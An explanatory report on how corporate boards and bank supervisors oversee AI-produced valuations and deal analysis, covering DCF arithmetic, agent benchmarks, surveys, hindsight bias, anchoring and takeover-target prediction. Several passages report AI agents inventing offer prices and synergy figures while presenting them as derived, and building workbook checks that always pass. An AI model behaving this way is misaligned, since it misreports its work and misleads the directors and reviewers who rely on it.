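# How corporate boards and bank supervisors oversee AI-generated valuation and deal analysis

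## What does AI produce for a board that is deciding on a deal, and who checks it?

A company's board of directors votes on any large acquisition the company makes and on any sale of the company itself. Directors rarely work out what a business is worth themselves. They rely on the company's managers and outside advisers for a valuation, an estimate of worth that is usually given as a range. Since about 2024, managers and advisers have begun using artificial intelligence for parts of the work: finding companies to buy, making forecasts, valuing the business, reading the seller's records and drafting papers for the board. If a bank makes the acquisition or does the analysis, a bank supervisor (a public authority that checks whether banks operate safely) may also want to know how well the people in charge understood the results.

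"AI" here refers to three kinds of software. A machine-learning model learns from past data to predict a number or a category, such as the price a company would fetch or whether it will receive a bid. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces text, code or spreadsheets in response to instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as search and spreadsheets to carry out multi-step tasks. A reviewer can compare a machine-learning model's past predictions with what happened, but a document produced by a language model or an agent can contain a mistake in any sentence or cell.

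### From the first list to the vote

Suppose a listed maker of industrial pumps wants to buy a smaller competitor. Its corporate development team, which looks for acquisitions, first lists candidates, a step called target identification. McKinsey's *Gen AI in M&A* (mergers and acquisitions) describes tools that combine language models trained on a company's deal history with machine-learning algorithms that group thousands of companies by business model, growth and market. One software company used such a tool to search a database of more than 40 million companies and had more than 500 scored candidates in less than a day. The team cut these to 15 and bought three. In a process like this, directors get involved after almost every candidate has dropped out, and they depend on the team to explain why.

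The team then forecasts how the target would perform under its new owner, often before the seller has shared its financial records. Bain (2026) describes a media company that used AI to collect public information, including LinkedIn pages, and estimate a target's workforce and spending from it. The company adjusted its valuation based on the estimate, which Bain reports was "within 90%" of the actual figures after the deal closed. This is a single successful case selected by Bain, a consultancy that advises on deals.

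Now the pump maker needs a price. Bankers have three standard ways of getting to one and usually set the results side by side. A discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF, adds up the cash the business should produce in future and reduces each year's amount for delay and risk. With C for the cash expected in a year, r for the yearly discount rate and TV for the value of everything after the last forecast year n, the sum is:

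value = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + … + (Cₙ + TV)/(1+r)ⁿ

A business expected to produce $10 million in cash a year for five years, with the cash growing by 2 percent a year after that, is worth about $117 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Roughly two-thirds of that value comes from the years after the first five. Lowering the discount rate to 9 percent raises the value by 14 percent, to about $134 million.

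The comparable-companies method values a company using the stock-market prices of similar listed companies. The analyst works out how many times their yearly earnings the market pays for them and applies that multiple to the target. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on deal work, includes a task of this kind, with a reference solution by finance professionals. The solution multiplies sustainable earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) of $7.52 million by 8.735, the median among peers, which gives $65.7 million for the whole business. Subtracting net debt of $11.3 million and a working-capital adjustment of $0.5 million leaves $53.9 million for the owners. Much of the work is deciding which earnings count as sustainable, based on 18 files that include emails and a chat export.

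The third method, past transactions (bankers say "precedent transactions"), applies the same arithmetic to the prices buyers paid for similar companies in earlier deals. Those prices usually include a premium for control, so the result is often higher.

Agents can now attempt all of this from start to finish. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of the sort that junior bankers do, including DCFs, comparable-company analyses, lists of possible buyers and client presentations, built with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the grading criteria, and bankers judged none of its outputs ready for a client. In November 2026 Hahn and colleagues reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest on their own longer tasks, meeting 57.6 percent of the criteria, and that leading models often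 calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. The two studies used different tasks, so their scores do not measure progress between the two models. Hahn and colleagues also did not let the agents ask the user questions, whereas an agent in a real deal team has colleagues to consult.

Those colleagues are the first check. In an advisory firm, an analyst or associate typically builds the valuation, a vice president or director reviews it, and a partner or managing director presents it. SS&C Intralinks' *AI in M&A Dealmaking*, a survey of 400 deal professionals in early 2026, found that 64 percent of analysts and associates regularly used AI for valuation, compared with 44 percent of partners and managing directors. Twelve percent of the senior group never used it for valuation. The gap could reflect a sensible division of labor in which senior staff judge the valuations that junior staff calculate,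 but a senior reviewer who has never used the tool may not know where to look for its mistakes. The technology chief of one large financial institution said he lacked a clear view of what his junior staff were doing with AI.

Meanwhile the pump maker carries out due diligence, its investigation of the target before it commits. The seller puts contracts, accounts and correspondence into a data room, a secure online archive, and the buyer's lawyers, accountants and bankers review them. AI can search and summarize the files and flag odd transactions. According to Baker Donelson's *The Deal Team's New Colleague*, deal teams also use it to draft disclosure schedules from the data room. The specialists who commissioned a summary should check it against the documents. That check does not always work. In the SS&C Intralinks survey, 40 percent of respondents reported an incident or near miss in the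 previous year in which invented AI output led to inaccurate diligence. The share was 53 percent among advisory firms and investment banks.

Before the vote, the target's board, and sometimes the buyer's, will probably receive a fairness opinion, a letter in which a financial adviser states whether the price is fair from a financial point of view. *Takeover Law and Practice* (2026), an annual guide by the law firm Wachtell Lipton, notes that these letters have been common in American public-company mergers since a 1985 Delaware court decision, although the law does not generally require them. If shareholders will see the opinion, FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, requires the adviser to disclose whether a fairness committee inside the firm approved it and whether anyone independently verified the information the company supplied. Wachtell Lipton's list of these disclosures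 does not include any about the software used in the analysis.

The last document is the board paper, which directors use to make their decision. Management drafts it, usually with the company secretary and the advisers, and AI may help with the drafting too. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance, asked company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months. Of the 73 public-company respondents who answered, 71 percent did not know. Some comments suggested that the AI users were managers preparing board materials.

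*As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of American public companies by Corporate Board Member and a research arm of Diligent, which sells board software. It found that 82 percent had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months, and roughly 30 percent had used it to summarize board materials. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), which doesn't sell board software, got a similar result in *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, where three in four of 777 board members said they use AI tools in board work. The full report, *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, warns that respondents chose to take part and that 57 percent of them use AI every day, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, a valuation can pass through a language model twice, once when management drafts the paper and again when a director asks for a summary. Only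 8 percent of the public companies in Deloitte's board survey expected human review or accuracy checks of what directors' AI tools produce.

### How common the practice is

Almost every figure on AI in deal work comes from a firm that sells deal advice or deal software. Deloitte, which advises on mergers, ran two surveys (Deloitte, 2025; Deloitte, 2026). The software company Datasite commissioned the largest international survey and published it in *Most Dealmakers Say Human-Only Decision-Making Is No Longer Defensible in Complex Deals* (2026).

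| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, first half of 2025 | Deal advice | 1,000 corporate and private equity leaders in the US | Has the organization built generative AI into its M&A work? | 86% yes |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Deal advice | Corporate and private equity organizations; summary gives no number | Which description best fits current use of AI in M&A? | 90% use it, 37% at several stages |
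| Bain, published 2026 | Deal advice | More than 300 M&A executives | Do you use AI tools for M&A? | 45% rely on them |
| SS&C Intralinks, early 2026 | Data rooms | 400 deal professionals in several regions | How far has the team integrated AI? | 49% fully at most stages, 41% partially |
| Datasite, March 2026 | Data rooms, deal-search and board software | 1,000 senior dealmakers in 27 countries | Do you use or explore AI for sourcing and screening? | 96% yes |

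Much of the spread in the survey results comes from how the question is worded. A team that has only seen a demonstration can say it is "exploring" AI. PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026) reports that the share in the Datasite survey fell from 96 to 43 percent when counting only regular or fully embedded use in sourcing and screening. McKinsey put moderate to high use of generative AI in deals at only 30 percent, and even among the keenest users, most worked with ordinary commercial chatbots. Answers also vary with seniority. In the SS&C Intralinks survey, more than two-thirds of firm leaders considered AI fully integrated in their deal work, compared with 29 percent of associates and analysts, who do most of the modeling.

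AI is used less in work that goes to the board. Half of Datasite's respondents used it regularly in due diligence, while 27 percent did not use it at all for board reporting. Forty-five percent wanted humans alone to decide whether to sign a deal, 33 percent wanted a human decision informed by AI, and 7 percent would go ahead on an AI recommendation without human review. None of these surveys measured how much of any particular valuation AI produced, so a director who wants to know has to ask.

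### Who answers to whom

Shareholders of any company can vote its directors out or sue them. If they sue, a court judges how the board reached its decision, including whether it was entitled to rely on its advisers. The pump maker's directors are accountable only to shareholders and the courts, so no bank examiner will read their board paper.

Bank supervisors oversee the same kind of analysis in three cases, one of which is when a bank buys another firm. Bank mergers in the United States generally need regulators' approval, and many took place in 2025, including Capital One's $35.3 billion purchase of Discover. The bank's directors then answer to both shareholders and supervisors for the same deal.

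Supervisors also take an interest when a bank uses a model to value its own assets or the property that borrowers pledge as collateral. If the model overvalues a building, the bank lends too much against it and loses money when the borrower defaults. Supervisors call this model risk, the chance of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The main safeguard is validation, in which people who can object check whether the model works for its purpose and where it fails. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists collateral valuation among the growing uses of AI in finance and holds the board and senior management ultimately accountable for the AI their institution uses.

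The remaining case is a bank that produces valuations for clients, such as when its investment-banking arm advises on a sale. The bank owns the model and bears the risk of lawsuits over a bad valuation. In 2014, in a case that did not involve AI, a Delaware court found Royal Bank of Canada liable for helping to mislead the board of its client Rural/Metro, partly by lowering its valuation until a buyer's offer looked fair. Bank supervisors examine how the bank controls its models, while the client's shareholders and the courts judge whether the client's directors decided well. Many advisory firms are not banks, so no bank supervisor has authority over the models behind the valuations they give boards.

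Management and the board divide the work the same way at a bank as at a manufacturer. Management chooses the software, supplies the data, runs the models and corrects the output. The board oversees this work by choosing or approving the advisers, asking what data and assumptions support the price, sending back weak analysis and voting on the deal. Directors meet only a few times a year and have no modelers of their own, so they are not expected to rebuild a valuation.

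Directors depended on other people's analysis long before AI. But a director who doubted a number could ask the analyst why she had chosen those peers or that growth rate, and she could explain because she had made the choice. When an agent makes the choice, the analyst may know only that the result looked reasonable. Running the agent again may not explain the choice, since the same request can produce different work. Hahn and colleagues averaged each model's scores over ten attempts at every task. Directors are therefore responsible for a decision based on analysis that they and the people who presented it may be unable to reproduce.

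## How does AI arrive at a valuation, and where does it go wrong?

The shortest form of a DCF needs only three inputs. If a business will produce cash C next year, and that cash then grows at a rate g every year forever, its value at a discount rate r is:

value = C/(r − g)

Take a business that will produce $100 million next year, with growth of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 9 percent. Its value is 100/(0.09 − 0.03), or $1,667 million. At a discount rate of 8 percent the value rises to $2,000 million, and at 10 percent it falls to $1,429 million. The growth rate matters just as much:

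| Discount rate | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1,667 million | $2,000 million | $2,500 million |
| 9% | $1,429 million | $1,667 million | $2,000 million |
| 10% | $1,250 million | $1,429 million | $1,667 million |

The figure of $1,667 million appears three times. A director who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the analyst expects a risky business to grow quickly or a safe one to grow slowly. She also cannot tell whether it is realistic to expect the business to produce $100 million. If it produces $90 million instead, the middle value drops to $1,500 million.

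Analysts have to estimate the discount rate. They usually calculate a weighted average cost of capital, or WACC, which blends the return that shareholders require with the interest that lenders charge. *FinForesight* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial forecasting, includes an example. A company gets 66 percent of its capital from shareholders and 34 percent from lenders. The risk-free interest rate is 2.4 percent, the stock market's expected return is 9 percent, and the company's beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the market, is 1.06. Shareholders therefore require 2.4 + 1.06 × (9 − 2.4), or about 9.4 percent. Lenders charge 4.4 percent, which costs the company 3.3 percent after tax relief. The weighted average is 7.3 percent. At that discount rate, with growth of 2.3 percent and after subtracting debt, each share is worth 33.02 yuan.

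Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, worked through all of these steps and answered 33.03 yuan, but the question had supplied every assumption. Changing the beta to 1.3 lowers the result by about a fifth, to about 26.6 yuan. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would find no error in either valuation.

### Models trained on market prices

A machine-learning model can skip the forecast and learn directly what investors pay for companies with particular characteristics. *Relative Valuation with Machine Learning* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) builds such models from decision trees, which sort companies into groups through a series of questions, such as whether profitability exceeds a certain level, and predict a price multiple for each group. The models predict three multiples: the market value of the shares relative to the accounting value of the owners' stake, and the value of the whole business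 relative to its assets and to its sales.

Geertsema and Lu then tested the models on data not used in training. The models were substantially more accurate than traditional ways of applying multiples, across different types of company and over time. Before publication, they estimated that the models reduced the median error by at least 5.6 to 31.4 percentage points, depending on the multiple. Profitability, growth, efficiency and financial soundness were important to the predictions, as DCF theory would suggest. Shares that the models rated as overpriced also tended to fall in the following month, and underpriced shares tended to rise. This is some evidence that the models had learned more than temporary market sentiment.

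A reviewer can also find out which companies lie behind such a prediction. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a study of private-company valuation, notes that Geertsema and Lu could express a predicted multiple as a weighted average of other companies' multiples. The model is then choosing peers, with a stated weight for each. (Other tools, such as Shapley values, divide a prediction among the inputs instead.)

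What an AI valuation means depends on the model's training data. A model that learns from stock prices predicts what a company's shares would trade at, which normally excludes the control premium. If investors are overpaying for a whole industry, the model learns the inflated prices. Private companies are harder to value because they have no daily share price and publish less. *What Makes a Peer?* addresses this by using observable valuations of private companies to measure how similar companies are. A board buying a private firm should therefore ask what kind of prices the model learned from.

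### Language models and agents

Analysts tend to use language models for smaller parts of a valuation, such as a list of peer companies, a long-term growth rate or a working spreadsheet, and put the output into their own analysis. The analyst still makes the final choice, although the model's suggestion may be the only one she considers.

An AI agent also has to choose the assumptions behind a valuation. *FinanceHarness* (2026), which describes a research agent for finance, shows the steps the agent took to value a listed company. The agent used a beta of 1.41 and an extra return of 5 percent for holding shares instead of risk-free bonds, and arrived at a discount rate of 11.6 percent. It projected revenue growth of 14 percent in the first year and 13 percent in the second. It used a calculator and a ready-made discounted cash flow (DCF) function for the arithmetic instead of relying on the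 language model. It valued the company at $233 a share, with 71 percent of the value of the business coming from the years after the five-year forecast. When the agent varied the discount rate and the long-term growth rate, the value ranged from $179 to $340 a share.

Someone who received only the $233 would not know how wide that range was. In one example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which compares AI investment reports with professional ones, the AI report gave a single target of $210 a share, while the professional report gave $175 for a bad outcome and $266 for a good one.

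### How well agents do the work

In 2026, research teams ran several tests of agents on complete financial tasks and generally found that they were better at building a spreadsheet than at deciding what should go into it.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on building 101 spreadsheets from scratch, including DCF valuations. An earlier version, *MBABench* (2026), took its tasks from modeling competitions and a training course, so the solutions might have been in a language model's training data. For the new version, finance experts wrote original tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break few of up to 126 rules of good practice, such as stating units and keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas. The top agent, which combined GPT-6 Astra (released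 in September 2026) with OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16 percent of the tasks. The most accurate agent got all the numbers right on 59 percent of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45 percent of the hardest tasks.

The 16 percent figure may be too high, because another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the grading and missed 11 percent of the violations in the 12 workbooks that human experts also graded. The number of tasks the same model passed also varied widely with the product built around it, although its numerical accuracy varied less. A board therefore needs to know which product its adviser uses as well as which model. Poeltl and colleagues did not measure how many human modelers would have passed. OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the research.

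In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 24 AI agents and 55 people to build a complete valuation from three years of a company's accounts, with no access to the internet or other analysts' forecasts. Senior analysts scored an average of 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, which was below all 12 senior analysts and 15 of the 18 juniors. Every agent scored higher on construction than on judgment, by a median of 26 points. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points.

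Lu and colleagues also trained an agent on examples of the same kind of work. Its valuations improved, but the gap did not close. They suspect that such training teaches an agent which values are plausible more readily than how to derive them. An agent could then propose a discount rate that is normal for the industry without checking whether it suits the company. A board member who checks only whether assumptions fall in the usual range would accept that rate.

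Lau and colleagues also measured how often the models' work on their banking tasks met a lower standard than client-ready, meaning it was acceptable or needed only light edits. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 16 percent of tasks. Bankers improved the models' scores by adding domain knowledge and formatting guidance that they would not normally have to spell out for a colleague. Some failures therefore come from instructions that leave out this information, and a firm that writes down its conventions should get better work from the same model.

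*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) reports a much more favorable result. On five shorter jobs, including comparing past deals, the three leading models scored between 4.09 and 4.31 out of 5, where 4 means the work needs only minor review. But language models did the grading, and two of the four graders were also being tested. Ahuja, an investment banker, worked alone with a handful of tasks, so his result is weaker evidence than the others.

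| Test | Work | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, April 2026 | 100 investment-banking tasks | Language model using bankers' criteria | GPT-5.4: 16% acceptable or nearly so |
| Ahuja, May 2026 | 5 capital-markets tasks | Four language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 4.31 out of 5 |
| Lu and colleagues, July 2026 | 196 complete company valuations | Program code, ranges from professional practice and a language model | Claude Fable 5: 53.4 out of 100 |
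| Poeltl and colleagues, October 2026 | 101 financial spreadsheets | Program code and a language model | GPT-6 Astra in Codex: 16% passed |

The scores measure different things, so the table does not rank the models or show a trend.

### Wrong inputs that give plausible prices

Poeltl and colleagues traced every wrong set of answers to a cause. In 44 percent of cases, agents had misread the instructions, such as by paying a full monthly salary twice a month because staff were on a two-week pay schedule. Another 28 percent came from a lack of professional judgment, such as comparing a gross profit that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. Technical failures such as blank answer cells caused 15 percent, faulty construction 11 percent and missing sense checks 2 percent.

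Misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of the failures among the leading Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 percent among the other agents. The leading agents rarely produced a broken spreadsheet. Instead, they put the wrong analysis in complete, well-organized workbooks, which a busy reviewer has less reason to check closely.

A valuation can also omit a whole step and still look reasonable. One task by Poeltl and colleagues asked for a company's value on July 20, 2027, but a standard spreadsheet function would have given its value at the end of 2026. At a discount rate of 9 percent, those 201 days make a difference of roughly 5 percent. In the same task, the discount rate and the value of the shares depended on each other. The correct procedure is to start with a guess and recalculate until the two are consistent. If an agent stops after one round, its price is inconsistent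 with its discount rate.

Invented inputs are harder still to spot. In 13 percent of the GPT-5.4 failures that Lau and colleagues examined, the agent made up figures to replace missing data. It typed in offer prices and estimates of synergies (the savings or extra sales a merger should bring) and presented them as if it had derived them. It also made logical errors, such as adding $75 million of cost savings to revenue in one merger model. In another case, an agent's pitch document gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A director could catch that inconsistency by reading carefully, but would need a source to check the synergy estimates.

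Checks inside the workbook do not help much if the agent designed them. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then "checked" it by confirming that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, the main error indicator could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. One agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100 percent and estimated a market about 50 times too large.

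Spreadsheet errors predate AI. Poeltl and colleagues recall that Barclays accidentally bought 179 extra assets when it took over parts of Lehman Brothers in 2008, because of an unclear spreadsheet that a junior associate had handled. A firm can usually ask the person what happened, and can trace the formulas if the workbook contains them. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 often typed in the key values instead of calculating them with formulas. If a director then asked what the business would be worth at a higher discount rate, entering the new rate in the spreadsheet might not update the valuation.

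### Peers that do not match

The choice of comparable companies can change a valuation as much as a DCF assumption can. In the task by Hahn and colleagues, the peers' median multiple of 8.735 put the value of the owners' share at $53.9 million. A group with a median of 10 would have put it at $63.4 million. The owners' share rises by 18 percent when the multiple rises by 14 percent because the debt stays the same.

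Lau and colleagues left the choice of peers to the agents, as a senior banker often leaves it to a junior. Scores across all the models averaged 42.7 percent on comparable-company tasks and 47.2 percent on DCFs. The scores also cover formatting and other matters, so they don't show how often the agents chose the wrong peers. The logical errors included applying an earnings multiple to a loss-making company, which produces a negative price that a board could easily recognize as wrong.

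A language model may also choose or adjust peers based on how it interprets their documents, and models interpret the same documents differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls on thirteen qualities, including uncertainty and how clearly managers spoke. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, where 1 would mean that they ranked the companies identically. Differences between transcripts that all the models agreed on explained 34 percent of the variation in scores. If a valuation adds a percentage point to the discount rate because one model rated management as unclear, using another supplier's model might well have avoided that increase.

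### Different answers on repeated runs

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Software developers can set a language model's "temperature" to zero, which is meant to remove the randomness in its choice of words. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) tested whether this makes numerical estimates consistent by asking models how strongly one quantity affects another, running each test 25 times at temperature zero. The larger models, including GPT-5.4, still gave substantially varying results, possibly because of hardware or software that outside users do not control. An analyst asks for a similar estimate when she wants to know how much a price rise would reduce sales, though the paper's subject was not finance.

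Results were steadier when Lau and colleagues ran banking tasks repeatedly. GPT-5.4 passed 16 percent of tasks on a typical attempt and passed 13 percent on all three attempts, so it mostly passed the same ones each time. Average scores changed by only one or two points between runs. But two attempts with similar grades can still contain different prices, because a price is only a small part of the grade.

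An analyst who runs an agent five times can give the board only the result that suits the deal, without altering anything. Running it several times is useful only if the directors, or someone reporting to them, can see all of the results.

### Hindsight in back-tests

Suppliers of valuation tools often support their claims with a back-test, in which they run the tool on past cases and compare its answers with what happened. This works well for a machine-learning model if the developers keep later data out of the training. But a language model has usually learned from a vast collection of text that may include news of the outcome it is supposed to predict. If asked to value a company as of 2019, it might draw on reports of the company's sale in 2021.

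*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how much a model's recall of past outcomes makes its forecasts look better. The researchers estimated how well Llama-3.3-70B could recall each outcome from its training data, which ended in December 2023. Its forecasts of companies' capital spending looked better where recall was higher, and a typical increase in recall made the forecasts' apparent effect about 12 percent stronger. Recall made no measurable difference for periods after the training data ended, a pattern that is hard to explain except by memory.

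Other evidence comes from stock trading. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites Benhenda's finding that models could reproduce the exact past prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American shares. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites another study in which much of the models' apparent advantage over the market disappeared once the researchers controlled for hindsight and for the omission of failed companies from the data. These studies don't show how large the effect is for takeovers, which are rarer than trades. It is probably largest for famous deals, which attract the most press coverage.

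Lau and colleagues limited their agents to files and databases from before a set date, but neither this nor blocking the internet can remove what a model learned in training. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) lists stronger remedies, such as training a model only on text from before each test date, and warns that a model's actual knowledge cutoff can differ by months from the date its supplier gives. Asking the model whether it remembers a deal's outcome may not be reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) examines whether a model's claims about its own knowledge can be trusted, and its title indicates that they cannot. The cleanest test uses only deals announced well after the training data ended, but there may be few of them, and a new model trained on later data needs a new set of deals.

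### Drift toward a suggested price

In the Rural/Metro case, human bankers lowered a valuation until the offer looked fair. A language model can shift its valuation toward an offer in a similar way without being asked to. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People who have just seen a number make estimates closer to it, even if the number is irrelevant.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that suggested figures shifted language models' estimates too, an effect known as anchoring, and illustrates this with a guess at a share price. Models that reason at length before answering were less affected, but none of the remedies in the study removed the effect completely. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and less of it in reasoning models.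 The strength of the effect varied considerably among the six open-source models in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025).

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models with low confidence in an answer are easy to sway even when the answer is right, while models that are confident in a wrong answer can resist. This matters for valuation because nobody has much reason to be confident about long-term growth rates or discount rates.

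These experiments used short estimates and simulated bargaining. A full DCF has many more assumptions that a suggested price can influence. Suppose a user mentions that the seller expects $2,000 million for the business with $100 million of cash flow. Lowering the discount rate from 9 to 8.5 percent and raising growth from 3 to 3.5 percent increases the value from $1,667 million to $2,000 million. Neither change would look strange in a board paper. One safeguard is for the agent or analyst to finish the valuation before learning the asking price.

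A model's own bias can also outweigh the evidence in its recommendation. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gives an example in which a model had one argument that a company's shares were worth 5 percent more than their price and two that they were worth 5 percent less. The model recommended buying. A single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

### How far apart human experts are

A human valuation might also have been wrong. Lu and colleagues collected professional workbooks in which two or three analysts had valued the same company independently. The median difference in the price per share was 25 percent, and in a tenth of cases the difference was more than 107 percent. The prices differed by more than 10 percent in all 14 comparisons in which the analysts had used the same year's accounts. The median difference in the discount rate was 1.47 percentage points. Raising the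 rate by that much in the example at the start would reduce the value from $1,667 million to $1,339 million.

The gap can widen when money is at stake. When Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake bought the computer maker Dell in 2013 for $13.75 a share, some shareholders went to court for a higher price. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (2016), the shareholders' expert valued the company at $28.61 a share and the company's expert at $12.68, a difference of about $28 billion for the whole company. Both experts were distinguished scholars and used DCF.

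The judge used his own DCF to value Dell at $17.62 a share. He acknowledged that a single figure gives a false impression of precision, because a company's value is "not a point on a line, but a range of reasonable values". In December 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that he should have given weight to the shares' market price and the sale price. The $17.62 is therefore no longer an authoritative valuation of Dell, but the reversal doesn't narrow the gap between the experts' figures.

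This spread makes it difficult to call an AI valuation wrong just because it differs from a banker's. It also allows a badly reasoned valuation to fall between two respectable ones. The Dell experts had to defend their assumptions under cross-examination, and a board can question its own adviser similarly, provided the adviser knows where the assumptions came from.

### Zillow Offers

Courts and boards usually deal with one valuation at a time, but Zillow, an American property website, acted on thousands. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses for cash, repaired them and resold them. The business depended on forecasting what each house would sell for three to six months later and basing its offer on that forecast. In early 2021 the company also began using the Zestimate, the automated valuation shown on its website, as an opening cash offer for some homes.

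Zillow increased its purchases that year. Shareholders who later sued the company alleged that managers had raised the model's prices to win more houses. If so, the losses reflect a management decision as well as a model error, and a board that reviewed only the model's accuracy would have missed part of the problem.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated. The business lost $881 million over the year.

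A buyer can lose money relying on a model that is right on average. Homeowners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the buyer ends up with a disproportionate number of the houses the model overvalued. Companies bidding against each other for a business face the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder with the most optimistic valuation.

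## How does AI pick acquisition targets, and how often is it right?

A list of acquisition targets can rank companies by how likely they are to attract a bid from any buyer, or by how good a purchase they would be for one particular buyer. The pump maker needs the second kind of list, but most published models predict likely targets because they can learn from records of whether a company received a bid in a given year.

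No database records good purchases in the same way. The pump maker may have made only six acquisitions, far too few to train a model. The results of each take years to appear, and managers can still argue about them because nobody can observe how the company would have done without the deal. Companies it considered and turned down have no result at all. The buyer's share price on the day of the announcement is available immediately, but it only measures what investors expect. Even correctly predicting who will receive a bid does little to show whether the bidder will gain. Tunyi (2021), in *Fifty years of research on takeover target prediction*, reports that shareholders in target companies typically gain 20 percent or more when a bid becomes public, while the effect on buyers' shares is insignificant.

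A company can also be a likely target because it is in trouble. Routledge, Sacchetto and Smith found in *Predicting Merger Targets and Acquirers from Text* that American companies whose annual reports used phrases such as "net loss" were more likely to receive a bid. Danbolt, Siganos and Tunyi (2016) found in *Abnormal returns from takeover prediction modelling* that prediction models pick out a disproportionate number of distressed companies. A buyer with a plan to fix such a business may want it, but another buyer could mistake a high score from the model for a recommendation to buy.

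### From a market to a ranked list

The team first chooses the universe, the set of companies that the model will consider. This might be every listed industrial company in North America, or every company in a commercial database. The team then builds features, the facts about each company that the model uses. Profitability, debt, cash and growth come from the company's accounts, and words and phrases come from its annual reports. Links between companies, such as shared investors or similar patents, come from other databases.

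During training, the model compares the features of companies in past years with a label showing whether each received a bid in the following year. The standard method since the 1980s is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight b, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of a bid = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

A total of −3.2 gives a probability of about 4 percent, and a total of −2.2 gives about 10 percent. Newer methods, including neural networks, let features interact in more complicated ways. The trained model then scores today's companies, software ranks them, and people shorten the list.

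All takeovers usually get the same label, even though their motives differ. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that takeovers meant to discipline poor managers were more often hostile, while those meant to combine two businesses were more often friendly. A friendly deal often came after a chief executive who owned a large stake or had ties to the founder decided to retire. A banker who knew the family might hear of that decision beforehand, but it would not show up in the company's accounts.

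A model can also score pairs of companies, which is closer to the pump maker's question. Yang (2024), in *A Deep Learning Method for Predicting Mergers and Acquisitions*, notes that most models predict only one side of a deal and so cannot recommend targets to a specific buyer. But the search is much harder with pairs, because 3,000 companies form about 9 million possible buyer-target pairs. If companies make 120 deals in a year, only one in 75,000 pairs is a deal. A pair model also still learns which deals companies made, not whether those deals turned out well.

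### Why most names on a list can be wrong

Suppose buyers acquire 120 of 3,000 companies in a year, or 4 percent, and a model identifies 70 percent of these targets but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other companies.

| | Acquired within a year | Not acquired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 84 | 288 | 372 |
| Not on the list | 36 | 2,592 | 2,628 |
| Total | 120 | 2,880 | 3,000 |

Only 84 of the 372 names are right, or about 23 percent. With b for the share of companies acquired (the base rate), r for the share of real targets caught and f for the share of other companies wrongly flagged, the calculation is:

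share of the list that is right = br/(br + (1 − b)f)

The wrong names outnumber the right ones because there are 24 times as many companies that nobody buys as companies that are acquired. If only 2 percent of companies were acquired, 12.5 percent of the names on the same model's list would be right. At the original acquisition rate, if the model wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other companies instead of 10 percent, about 59 percent of the names would be right.

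This model classifies 2,676 of the 3,000 companies correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it 89 percent accurate, even though a program that never flagged any company would be 96 percent accurate.

Test data with equal numbers of targets and other companies also make the list look more accurate. With 120 of each, the model would flag 84 targets and 12 other companies, so 87.5 percent of its list would be right. In a 1986 study that Tunyi says changed the field, Palepu criticized the use of equal samples in both training and testing, and arbitrary cut-offs for deciding which scores count as a prediction. His own model had low predictive ability, and he concluded that investors could not earn unusual returns by buying the shares it picked.

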